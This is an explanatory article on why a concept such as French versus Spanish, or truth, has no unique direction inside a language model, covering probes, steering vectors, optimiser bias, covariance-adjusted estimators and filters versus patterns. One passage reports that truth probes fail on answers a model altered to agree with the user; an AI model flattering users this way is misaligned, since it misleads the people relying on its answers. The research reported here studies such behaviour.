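# Why a concept has no single direction in a language model: equally accurate probes and the choice of inner product

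## What is a concept direction, and what are its uses?

A concept direction is a vector that researchers propose as a representation of a concept inside a language model, such as truth, grammatical gender, or whether a text is in French or Spanish. Only where the vector points matters, so doubling its length gives the same concept direction. Researchers mainly use these vectors to read a concept from a model's internal state, and to change the concept by adding the vector to that state while the model runs. For many concepts, though, several quite different vectors work about equally well for reading the concept, and the standard methods for finding one give different results. That makes it hard to say which vector, if any, is the model's representation of the concept. Part of the difficulty is geometric, since it depends on how one measures lengths and angles inside a model.

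### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation as a running sum. Each token position starts with a vector from a lookup table. Every layer then adds to that vector twice, through an attention block that brings in information from earlier positions and a feed-forward block that processes the position's own vector. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called an activation, written h, and has d coordinates. Gaperon, the LLaMA-type model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a d of 4,096, so a sentence of twenty tokens produces 640 activations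 of 4,096 numbers each. The last position matters most for prediction because only it has access to the whole text so far.

Suppose someone wants to know whether the activations at layer 20 carry the difference between French and Spanish. They run passages in both languages through the model, keep the activations and label them. A linear probe is then a weight vector w with an offset b, and its score for an activation is

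s = w·h + b,

where w·h means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. A positive score counts as Spanish, a negative one as French. Logistic regression, a common way of fitting a probe, turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and picks the w and b whose probabilities best match the labels. With 4,096 weights to adjust, a probe can simply memorise a small set of examples, so the figure that counts is its accuracy on held-out examples, which played no part in the fitting.

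Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced probes as a general tool for studying neural networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They worked with image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers, because a probe measures the network without changing it. In an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, they found that layers with random weights reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. High accuracy therefore shows that a simple weighted sum can recover the information, but not that the network has learned anything about the concept or that later layers use what the probe picks up.

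The language of a text is easy to read from a model's activations. In *CLaS-Bench*, a benchmark covering 32 languages, Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish one language from the others. The probes were more than 99% accurate from layer 14 onward.

Changing the concept takes a steering vector v. While the model runs, the researcher replaces an activation h with

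h + αv,

where the number α sets the strength, and the remaining layers carry on from the altered activation. One simple choice for v is the difference in means, δ: the average activation on Spanish text minus the average on French text. Another is to reuse the probe's weights w. Gurgurov and colleagues tried both, with 70 questions in each of the 32 languages, and scored the replies on whether they came out in the target language and whether they still answered the question. On a combined scale running to 100, with French as the target, the difference in means scored 96.4 and the probe weights 89.7. For Spanish the figures were 94.7 and 78.7, and for Greek 88.4 and 9.0. So a vector from a family of near-perfect probes can be almost useless for steering. The comparison is not quite even, since the means came from 10 million tokens per language and the probes from 100,000 examples per class,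 and some of the gap may come from that. Strength matters too: in early layers a large α badly damaged the coherence of the replies, while later layers needed a larger α to show any effect.

### From the last layer to the next word

Most of the theory about concept directions concerns the very end of the computation. After the last layer the model normalises the vector at the final position, which brings it to a standard scale, and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix with one row per token; Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, give the step in full. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write λ(x) for the vector that summarises the text x at this point and γ(y) for the row that belongs to token y. The product λ(x)·γ(y) is the token's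 score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / (the sum of exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)) over all tokens y′).

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. LLaMA-2, the model Park and colleagues used in their experiments, has one vector γ(y) for each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

Introductions to language models generally use "embedding" for a token's entry in the lookup table at the start of the computation, which depends only on that token. In work on concept directions, λ is called the context embedding, and it depends on the entire text so far. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) notes that some models use the same matrix at the start and end of the computation, which makes the two kinds of embedding even easier to confuse.

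A short calculation shows why the final layer attracts theorists. Take the French word "année" and its Spanish counterpart "año", and compare their probabilities after the same text. The denominator is the same for both words, so it cancels:

log [P(año | x) / P(année | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(año) − γ(année)).

The difference between two words' unembedding vectors is therefore a probe on the context embedding. It predicts which of the two words comes next and doesn't need to be fitted to labelled examples.

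### Lengths, angles and covariance

Once there are two candidate directions for a concept, the natural thing to ask is how similar they are. The vectors alone do not settle that. Someone also has to choose an inner product, a rule that assigns lengths and angles:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv.

Here M is a symmetric, positive definite matrix, which means that every vector other than zero gets a positive squared length ⟨u, u⟩. If M is the identity matrix, the rule is the Euclidean one and the inner product is the ordinary product u·v. Cosine similarity divides out the lengths:

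cos(u, v) = ⟨u, v⟩ / (√⟨u, u⟩ √⟨v, v⟩).

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is 1 when they point in the same direction, −1 when they point in opposite directions, and 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles), which means ⟨u, v⟩ = 0.

The choice of M can change the angle between two vectors even when the vectors stay the same. In two dimensions, let u = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1). Their Euclidean cosine is about 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees. If M has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), both vectors have length 1 and they are orthogonal. A cosine of 0.71 between two French–Spanish directions therefore depends on the inner product as well as the directions. Using Euclidean cosines is also a choice of inner product, even when a paper doesn't mention it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the common claims about linear representation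 do not themselves need an inner product, but much of the evidence for them, including cosines and lengths, does.

Removing a direction from an activation by projection also requires an inner product. Researchers usually scale the direction to a vector u of length 1 and replace the activation h with h − (u·h)u, which removes the component of h along u under the Euclidean inner product. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) did this to Llama 3.1 8B with directions it had linked to particular languages. Removing the Portuguese directions made the model substantially worse at predicting Portuguese text and barely affected other languages. Removing the English directions, however, changed almost nothing, perhaps because English is connected to so much else in the model.

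The last piece of equipment is covariance, a record of how coordinates vary together. For activations with mean h̄, the covariance matrix is

Σ = the average of (h − h̄)(h − h̄)ᵀ.

A positive entry in row i and column j means that coordinates i and j tend to be high together. For any vector u, uᵀΣu is the variance of the scores u·h, so Σ also describes how widely the data spread along each direction. Σ depends heavily on which data are used. Spanish activations alone give one matrix, French and Spanish activations pooled give another, and the unembedding vectors of the whole vocabulary give a third, which involves no running text.

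### Three readings of the linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts are directions goes back to word vectors. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a set of word vectors, scored 75% on early tests of such analogies but under 30% on a larger one. The name "linear representation hypothesis" became popular after 2022. Lee and colleagues count 2 new papers using it that year and 447 in 2025. The strong form of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are directions, is false, because researchers have found transformers that represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, is nearly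 impossible to refute, because any counterexample can count as one of the features that aren't directions.

Even when a concept seems linear, the phrase "represented as a direction" is unclear, and Park and colleagues distinguish three meanings. They treat a concept as anything that can vary while everything else stays fixed, and specify it with pairs of words that differ only in that concept.

On the subspace reading, the differences within such pairs all lie along one line, so γ(año) − γ(année) points the same way as the difference for any other French–Spanish pair. Park and colleagues checked this for 27 concepts in LLaMA-2. For each pair, they averaged the differences of the remaining pairs and measured how well the pair's own difference aligned with that average. The differences aligned far better than those of random word pairs for every concept except the relation of a thing to its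 part, such as "bus" and "seats". The French–Spanish direction is estimated from 35 pairs and is noisy, partly because the same token can appear in unrelated words. The French word "est", for example, is also a fragment of "estuary".

The measurement reading identifies the concept with a probe. The calculation with "année" and "año" implies that if all the pair differences share a direction, that direction predicts the choice between the two words in any pair. Park and colleagues applied their French–Spanish direction to 218 French and 214 Spanish contexts from Wikipedia. The French contexts scored negative and the Spanish ones positive, while a male–female direction did not separate them. Lee and colleagues point out that this is narrower than ordinary probing, which learns w from labelled examples and may find a different direction. Park and colleagues explain that if the French examples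 were disproportionately about men, a fitted probe could pick that up, but the direction from word pairs would not.

On the intervention reading, a concept's direction is the vector that changes that concept and leaves others alone. For the text "Long live the", LLaMA-2's most likely next word is "king". When Park and colleagues added a male–female vector to λ, "queen" became the most likely at a strength of 0.2, and "king" was no longer in the top five at 0.3. Across a set of such texts, the vector barely changed the relative probability of "king" and "King", which differ only in capitalisation. They computed the vector from the word-pair direction using the causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal.

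The theory that links the three readings covers only the final layer, but most probing and steering happens in the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues also insist on distinguishing how a representation forms from how the model uses it, and this distinction applies across the readings. A probe can show that a concept has become linearly readable in an activation, but a probe alone cannot establish that the rest of the model relies on that concept.

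None of these readings guarantees a unique direction in practice, where researchers have a finite set of labelled activations from some middle layer. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction estimated from such data may also capture other factors that accompanied the concept in the data. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that it is unclear what makes an ideal probe, and they assume that one is given. Suppose two researchers each find a direction that tells French from Spanish almost perfectly on held-out text, but the two directions differ. One may steer the model better than the other, and perhaps neither matches anything the model itself relies on. Their accuracy alone doesn't settle whether either direction is the model's representation of the concept.

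## Why can many different directions classify a concept equally well?

Two researchers can get different but equally accurate French–Spanish probes for at least four reasons. They may have fewer labelled activations than each activation has coordinates, so the data leave much of the probe undetermined. Accuracy may hardly depend on the probe's exact direction. The model may encode the difference between the languages several times. The French and Spanish texts may also differ in something other than language, which a probe can use instead. Collecting more examples of the same kind solves only the first of these problems.

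### Fewer examples than dimensions

Take 500 labelled activations with 4,096 coordinates each, a probe w, and a vector u that is orthogonal to all 500. For every training activation h,

(w + u)·h = w·h + u·h = w·h.

The probes w and w + u give the same training scores, so we can't use the training data to choose between them. The 500 activations span at most 500 dimensions, which leaves at least 3,596 dimensions from which to pick u. The vector u can also have any length. If it is orthogonal to w and much longer than w, then w + u points almost 90 degrees away from w.

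Scores on new text can still change, because a new activation h is rarely a weighted sum of the old ones, so u·h is usually not zero. If activations vary a lot along u, it adds noise and held-out accuracy falls, but in most directions they vary very little. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B's activations on true and false statements had fewer than 100 effective dimensions, although each activation has 8,192 coordinates. A probe can therefore contain a large u in such a direction while barely lowering held-out accuracy.

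More training data reduces this ambiguity but doesn't eliminate it. Once the training activations span all 4,096 dimensions, no nonzero u is orthogonal to all of them. But the probe can still change considerably along directions in which the activations barely vary, with little effect on any score.

This also makes the Euclidean cosine a poor way to compare probes. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, using 24 datasets and three language models. They asked whether a probe's similarity to one trained on the second dataset predicted its performance there. When the matrix M in the inner product was the covariance of the second dataset's activations, the cosine accounted for at least 93% of the variation in performance in every condition. The Euclidean cosine accounted for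 as little as 6%.

### How training settles on one separator

For perfect training accuracy, the scores don't even have to stay the same. Each example only has to fall on the right side:

y(w·h + b) > 0,

with y = 1 for Spanish and y = −1 for French. If two probes satisfy all 500 conditions, so does their sum, and so does any small enough tilt of either one. The perfect separators therefore form a continuous cone of directions. When none of the 500 activations is a weighted sum of the others, the cone is never empty, whatever the labels. Someone could assign "French" and "Spanish" by tossing a coin and still find a probe with no training errors.

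This happens in practice. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted probes for 148 concepts, such as "horse" and "building", to activations from the image classifier ResNet50. With 100 training images per concept, the probes could separate all 148 concepts perfectly.

Which separator comes out then depends on the training procedure. Logistic regression penalises each example by log(1 + e^(−ys)), where s is its score. Once every example is on the right side, doubling the weights and the offset lowers every penalty, so no finite probe is the best one. The weights keep growing, and what matters is the direction in which they grow. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked this out for gradient descent, which repeatedly moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the total penalty fastest. For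 a probe without an offset, after t steps,

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a score of at least 1 on its own side. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, so ŵ eventually dominates. It is called the maximum-margin solution because its boundary leaves the widest possible gap to the nearest examples. The reason is that an example's influence on the next step shrinks exponentially as its score grows, until only the examples closest to the boundary count.

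The probe's direction converges to ŵ from any starting point, but slowly. The gap shrinks like 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. Two runs that stop at different times can return noticeably different vectors, both with perfect training accuracy.

The maximum-margin solution also depends on conventions. "Shortest" here means shortest in Euclidean length, so an ordinary logistic probe already involves a choice of inner product, and rescaling one coordinate can change the solution's direction. The treatment of the offset b matters too. It is common to append a 1 to every activation and treat b as one more weight. Soudry and colleagues point out that gradient descent then minimises ‖w‖² + b² instead of ‖w‖², which generally gives a different solution.

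Adam, the standard optimiser in deep learning, can converge to a different direction from gradient descent. It divides each coordinate's step by the recent size of that coordinate's gradient, so weights with small gradients move about as fast as weights with large ones. Soudry and colleagues ran both methods to zero training error on a small two-dimensional dataset, and after two million passes through the data Adam had not converged to the maximum-margin direction. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam instead maximises a margin measured relative to the largest absolute weight, rather than the Euclidean length of the weight vector. Suppose the data consist of one Spanish example at (3, 1) and one French example at (−3, −1). The Euclidean solution points along (3, 1). If the only limit is that no weight may exceed 1 in absolute value, the best choice is (1,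 1). These directions are 27 degrees apart, and both classify the two examples perfectly.

That proof leaves out ε, a small constant that real implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. With ε included, Adam eventually turns towards the Euclidean solution. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows that it first comes close to maximising the other margin and turns only much later. If the step size at step t is proportional to 1/t, the delay grows exponentially as ε gets smaller, and ε is usually 10⁻⁸. The turn can raise or lower accuracy on new data. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) also constructs datasets on which Adam reaches the Euclidean solution when it uses one example per step. The direction people report for "Spanish" can therefore depend on training details such as the step-size schedule, which few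 people would count as part of what "Spanish" means to a model.

Researchers usually regularise the probe to get a reproducible answer. Adding a penalty λ‖w‖² to the loss gives a single best probe for each positive λ. It also removes the arbitrary vector u, which adds length without improving any score. As λ approaches zero, the direction approaches the Euclidean maximum-margin solution. Penalising the sum of the absolute weights instead leads to a different solution, so two researchers with the same data and the same λ will agree because they share a penalty.

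With enough data, the probe's direction can stop depending on the optimiser. If the activations span the whole space and the classes overlap, so that no probe separates them perfectly, the logistic loss has a single minimum even without a penalty, and any optimiser that converges will find it. For a concept as easy to classify as the language of a text, it may take a great many examples before the classes overlap.

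### How little accuracy depends on the angle

Even a perfectly known distribution leaves many good probes. Suppose the French and Spanish activations form two Gaussian clouds, equally likely, with standard deviation 1 in every direction and means six units apart. The best probe points from one mean to the other. A probe at angle θ to it sees the means only 6 cos θ apart, while the spread of the scores stays at 1. With the threshold halfway between the means, its accuracy is

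Φ(3 cos θ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Angle to the best probe | Accuracy | Expected errors in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99.9% | 1 |
| 30° | 99.5% | 5 |
| 45° | 98.3% | 17 |
| 60° | 93.3% | 67 |
| 75° | 78.1% | 219 |

The curve is flat near the top because the cosine changes slowly at small angles and Φ(3) is already close to 1. On a thousand held-out examples, a probe 30 degrees off makes about four more mistakes than the best one, a difference that random variation in the sample can easily obscure.

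Two probes that lie 45 degrees from the best one on opposite sides are orthogonal to each other, and both are 98.3% accurate. Four mutually orthogonal probes can each lie 60 degrees from the best one. For example, if the difference between the means is spread evenly over four coordinates, each coordinate alone reaches 93.3% accuracy. Two accurate probes can therefore have a Euclidean cosine of zero even when the classes differ in a single, simple way.

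Real activations don't spread equally in all directions, but the signal-to-noise formula in *Comparing Linear Probes*, by Ying and colleagues, extends the calculation to them. If both classes have the same covariance and the scores are Gaussian, the accuracy is still Φ(½D cos θ), provided that θ is measured with the within-class covariance as M. D is the distance between the class means along the best probe, in standard deviations. Ying and colleagues estimate that D exceeds 20 on every language-model task they tried. At D = 20, a probe 80 degrees from the best one would still be 95.9% accurate. Estimates of D tend to be too high when there are fewer examples than dimensions, so the angle a probe can be off by without losing much accuracy is probably smaller.

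A larger test set would show which of two probes is slightly better, and with unlimited data one could identify the best classifier exactly, but the extra data would not make the probes near it any less accurate.

### Encoding a concept more than once

Suppose one coordinate of the activation tracks accents, another tracks common words such as "el" and "le", and the two always have the same value. Then the probes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) give identical scores on every text, so no amount of data could distinguish them. If each coordinate has its own noise, an average of the two does better than either, so there is a best probe. But each coordinate may still classify very well by itself.

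Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a procedure that exposes this kind of redundancy, called iterative nullspace projection. They wanted to remove information such as gender from representations of text. For a concept with two values, the steps are:

1. Fit a linear probe for the concept.
2. Project every vector onto the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors to which the probe gives a score of zero before any offset. This removes the component along w.
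3. Fit a new probe to what is left, and repeat until no probe does better than guessing.

Each new probe is orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe word vectors, using the 7,500 words most associated with each gender, along with neutral ones. They had picked these words using a single direction, the difference between "he" and "she", so a good linear probe was bound to exist at the start. Accuracy at telling the male and female groups apart fell from 100% to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after all 35. Removing ten hand-picked differences, such as "woman" minus "man", only reduced it to 80.7%. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions. After 35 rounds, a small nonlinear network could still recover gender with 85% accuracy.

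However, we can't infer the number of separate encodings from the number of rounds, because a misaligned probe removes only part of a difference and leaves the rest for later rounds. In the Gaussian example, the classes differ in only one way. If the first probe is 45 degrees off, projecting it out leaves the means 4.2 standard deviations apart, and a new probe reaches 98.3% again. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tests a more direct method, which projects out the difference between the class means in a single step. Every possible probe then has the same average score on both classes. On gendered words, that one projection hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method did.

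Language models show a similar pattern for truth. In the truthfulness study, Ying and colleagues trained probes on many kinds of true and false statements together and applied the iterative method to Llama-3.3-70B. The first five directions were mutually orthogonal, and all were accurate across the domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on statements about insider trading. It is harder to tell whether the model stores truth five times, or once in a form that five imperfect probes can all detect. More data of the same kind won't make the extra directions inaccurate.

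### Concepts that occur together in the data

A probe only has to separate the examples it is given. If most photographs of horses show grass, a grass detector is a fairly good horse detector. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how much of a probe's accuracy could come from such associations. For each concept, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without. They then ran it on further images without the concept and collected 50 that it wrongly marked as positive. They trained a second probe with these false positives in place of the real positives, so the second "horse" probe was trained without any images of horses.

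On held-out images, half of which contained the concept, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the probes trained on false positives averaged 74%, while guessing would give 50%. The mean cosine similarity between the two kinds of probe was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues argue from this that accuracy is an unreliable measure of alignment, meaning how far a probe captures the intended concept and not the things that usually appear with it.

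The accuracy figure supports the argument more strongly than the similarity does. Some of the similarity comes from the experiment's design, because both probes used the same 50 negative images and the first probe selected the positives for the second. The false positives for "dog" also seemed to involve features of living animals in general, not just background, and those features are arguably part of what a dog is.

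A further test, less exposed to these objections, replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random scenes that did not contain the concept. The accuracy of the ordinary probes fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, while that of probes trained to match the outline of the object fell only from 63.3% to 59.0%. Since even the outline-trained probes scored below 60% on the new images, part of the drop may come from the way the network processes such artificial images. The ordinary directions still had some connection to their concepts, since a small move along the "dog" direction raised the predicted probability of dog breeds about 70% of the time, against roughly 50% for most unrelated classes.

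More training images improved the logistic probes on both the original and the altered test sets. This makes sense if horses usually but not always appear on grass, because a larger sample contains more horses on beaches, and the probe can adjust to them. If every horse in the source stands on grass, taking a larger sample from it doesn't help.

The same problem arises with truth probes in language models. Ying and colleagues trained probes on several kinds of data, and each was nearly perfect on its own kind. The probes for factual, logical, fictional and ethical statements also worked on one another's data, but they failed on answers that the model had changed to agree with the user. On those answers, they ranked a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe trained on all the data together did well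 on every kind, so a more general direction existed, but the narrower datasets were not enough to identify it.

The direction depends on the dataset more often for some concepts than for others. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) looked for directions such as the one from "two" to "three" in 46 image models, using handwritten digits, raised fingers and other kinds of picture (*Do vision models know that three is three?*). They detected a consistent direction within one kind of picture in 99.1% of tests, but a direction from one kind carried over detectably to another in only 52.2%. Directions carried over in 99.3% of tests for dog to horse and 18.3% for dry to wet.

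One check is how well surface features alone predict the label. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies how models rank instructions, argues that this is a fairer baseline for a probe than guessing. Its best probe scored 0.97, 17 points above a classifier using only surface features. The check covers only the features someone thought to include.

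## Why do standard methods return different directions from the same data?

Two researchers with the same labelled activations, even an unlimited number of them, can get different French–Spanish directions if they use different estimators. Difference in means, logistic regression and principal component analysis solve different problems, and they give the same direction only when the activations within each class spread out in particular ways.

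A two-dimensional example shows most of why the methods disagree. Suppose French activations have mean (−3, 0) and Spanish activations have mean (3, 0). Both classes are Gaussian and equally common, and both have the covariance matrix Σ with rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). This within-class covariance describes how activations vary around their own class's mean. On average, the languages differ only in the first coordinate. The second coordinate might track how formal a text is, which is the same on average in both languages. Within each language, more formal texts also tend to have a higher first coordinate, so the covariance between the two coordinates is positive, here 0.8.

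### Difference in means and the linear discriminant

In the example, the difference in means is

δ = (3, 0) − (−3, 0) = (6, 0).

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that, of all probes with Euclidean length 1, the one along δ puts the two classes' average scores furthest apart. The formula for δ does not include the spread within each class. How the examples are paired doesn't matter either, because averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector as subtracting one class mean from the other, as Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*.

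For classification, the distance between the averages matters only relative to the spread around them. Linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, therefore looks for the w that maximises

(w·δ)² / (wᵀΣw).

This is the squared distance between the average scores, divided by the variance of the scores within a class. The solution is

w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ,

where ∝ means "proportional to". Whitening shows why. In coordinates where Σ is the identity, every direction has the same spread, so the best probe points straight from one mean to the other. Translating that probe back into the original coordinates gives Σ⁻¹δ.

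In the example, Σ⁻¹δ is about (16.7, −13.3), which is proportional to (1, −0.8) and lies 39 degrees from δ. The second coordinate carries no information about language by itself, but it gets a large weight because it helps cancel noise in the first. If a text is one unit more formal than average, its first coordinate is 0.8 higher on average, and the weight of −0.8 subtracts that amount. The average scores stay 6 apart, while the standard deviation within each class falls from 1 to 0.6.

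With the threshold halfway between the means, the difference in means is 99.87% accurate, making about one error in 740 examples. The discriminant makes about three errors in ten million. A test set of 200 examples would usually be too small to tell them apart, because both would classify all 200 correctly about three times out of four.

The two vectors do very different things when added to an activation. Adding δ carries the French mean exactly onto the Spanish mean:

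(−3, 0) + (6, 0) = (3, 0).

Scaling the probe vector so that it moves the first coordinate by the same amount gives

(−3, 0) + (6, −4.8) = (3, −4.8).

The first coordinate is now typical of Spanish, but formality has dropped by 4.8 standard deviations. Allowing for the correlation, the new point is 8 standard deviations from the Spanish mean, so natural Spanish text would practically never produce it. A smaller step doesn't solve the problem. Adding just enough of the probe vector to the French mean to match the Spanish mean's score gives (0.66, −2.93). This point is only 61% of the way to the Spanish mean along the first coordinate, and the rest of the increase in score comes from making the text less formal. Steering experiments are needed to test whether such a push makes a real model's output worse.

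### Logistic regression and ridge regularisation

The formula for logistic regression contains no covariance matrix, yet in this example it leads to the same direction as the discriminant. For Gaussian classes with the same covariance,

log [P(Spanish | h) / P(French | h)] = (Σ⁻¹δ)·h + a constant.

Each Gaussian contributes a quadratic term in h, and the two terms cancel because the covariances are equal. This leaves a weighted sum of the coordinates, which is the kind of function that logistic regression fits. The fitted weights therefore converge to Σ⁻¹δ as the amount of data grows.

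A fitted probe can be far from that limit. When the error rate is three in ten million, a sample of a few thousand examples will almost certainly be perfectly separable. Gradient descent then slowly approaches the maximum-margin solution, as Soudry and colleagues showed. If all the weights start at zero and the classes are the same size, the first step of gradient descent points exactly along δ. A very strong penalty on the weights also produces a direction close to δ, because it keeps the weights near zero.

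Ridge regularisation makes the path between the discriminant and the difference in means explicit. It adds a constant λ to the variance of every coordinate before inverting the covariance matrix:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ,

where I is the identity matrix. In the two-dimensional example, this gives:

| λ | Direction | Angle from δ | Expected errors per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (discriminant) | (1, −0.8) | 39° | 0.3 |
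| 1 | (1, −0.4) | 22° | 16 |
| 3 | (1, −0.2) | 11° | 200 |
| 10 | (1, −0.07) | 4° | 730 |
| infinite (difference in means) | (1, 0) | 0° | 1,350 |

Sadeghi and Becker computed this family for true and false answers and for positive and negative reviews, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They expressed λ as a multiple of the average within-class variance per coordinate because the models' activations differ in scale. This variance is about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. A λ of 1 would therefore give a direction close to δ in Llama and an almost unregularised discriminant in Gemma.

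In all six combinations of model and concept, reading worked best when λ was close to the average variance. The best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for δ. A modest test set would reveal a gap that large, so difference in means isn't always a nearly perfect probe, even though it is one in the two-dimensional example. The covariance-adjusted directions were roughly 63 to 76 degrees from δ (cosines of 0.25 to 0.46).

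With real language models, there are usually fewer examples than coordinates, so the estimated Σ has no inverse and the discriminant formula can't be used. Sadeghi and Becker show that as λ approaches zero, the ridge formula instead gives the part of δ that is orthogonal to every training example's deviation from its class mean. All the French training examples then have one identical score and all the Spanish ones another. This perfect separation is again a result of the small sample.

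### The first principal component

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the data vary most, without using labels. In the example, pooling the French and Spanish activations raises the variance of the first coordinate from 1 to 10, because the two means are far apart. The first principal component is about (1, 0.09), which is 5 degrees from δ, on the opposite side from the discriminant.

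The first principal component comes this close only because language is the largest source of variation. If formality instead had a standard deviation of 5 and no effect on the first coordinate, the first principal component would be (0, 1), which measures formality and classifies language no better than guessing. The difference in means would still be (6, 0).

A principal component has no preferred sign either, since the data have the same variance along u and −u. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar et al., 2026) describes a common method. The researcher takes the differences between paired activations, here from correct and incorrect programs, subtracts their average, computes the first principal component, and chooses its sign by majority vote over labelled examples. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this method can miss correctness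 altogether if program length or formatting causes more of the variation. Difference in means can't miss it for that reason, but it mixes correctness with every other systematic difference between the two sets of programs.

Subtracting the average can also remove the difference that the researcher is looking for. If every pair in the example is Spanish minus French, and the pairs are otherwise random, the average of the paired differences is δ, so subtracting it leaves only the variation within the classes. The first principal component of that variation is (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from δ and 94.3% accurate. Reversing a random half of the pairs beforehand prevents this and gives a direction within 3 degrees of δ.

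### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into the same problem before it became familiar in language model research. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish filters from patterns in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from a recording. A pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel of the recording, such as each scalp electrode.

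The simplest example has two channels. One records a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the signal appears only in the first channel. The filter is right for controlling a computer with brain activity, but a surgeon looking for the source of the activity would make a serious mistake by assuming it is wherever the weights are large.

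In a second example, the class means differ only in the first channel, but the discriminant gives the second channel twice as much weight. So the size of a channel's weight doesn't measure how much of the signal the channel contains.

Haufe and colleagues also give a conversion. A pattern belongs to a model that runs from the signal to the data,

h = a·s + noise,

where s is the strength of the signal and a is the pattern. A filter runs the other way and estimates the signal as w·h. If the remaining noise is uncorrelated with that estimate, the pattern that goes with the filter is

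a = Σₕw / (the variance of w·h).

Here Σₕ is the covariance of all the activations pooled, not the within-class covariance. Each entry of a is the slope from an ordinary regression of one coordinate on the probe's score. In the French–Spanish example, Σₕ has rows (10, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Multiplying it by the discriminant (1, −0.8) gives (9.36, 0), so the conversion recovers the direction of δ.

The accuracy of the pattern depends on the filter it comes from. If we use δ as the probe and convert it, we get a vector proportional to (1, 0.08), because the scores along δ still contain noise from formality and some of that noise ends up in the pattern. Researchers should therefore convert probe weights, but they have no reason to convert a difference in means.

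Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, where they knew the true pattern. Unregularised classifier weights had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern, while the converted patterns reached at least 0.96. Regularising the weights by penalising their squares raised their correlation to 0.76, and penalising their absolute values raised it to 0.65, both still well below the converted patterns. A filter with few nonzero weights can extract a signal that is present in many channels, so sparse weights don't imply a sparse pattern.

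Real brain recordings allowed a physical check, because the electrical fields of different sources add up at the scalp. For five rhythms recorded from a resting person, a single source in the brain explained each pattern with a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98, and each filter with a correlation of 0.27 to 0.56.

Neural networks have no equivalent physical check, but researchers can plant a concept and see what changes. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) did this with image classifiers, for example by adding timestamps to photographs of skin lesions. They then compared each estimated direction with the difference between activations with and without the concept. For a concept with two values, the pattern is the difference in means. It aligned better with the planted concept than classifier weights did in every layer they tested, although the weights separated the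 images better. The comparison somewhat favours the difference in means, since the standard they used is itself a difference between activations, but it is still informative if the goal is to reproduce the change that a concept makes.

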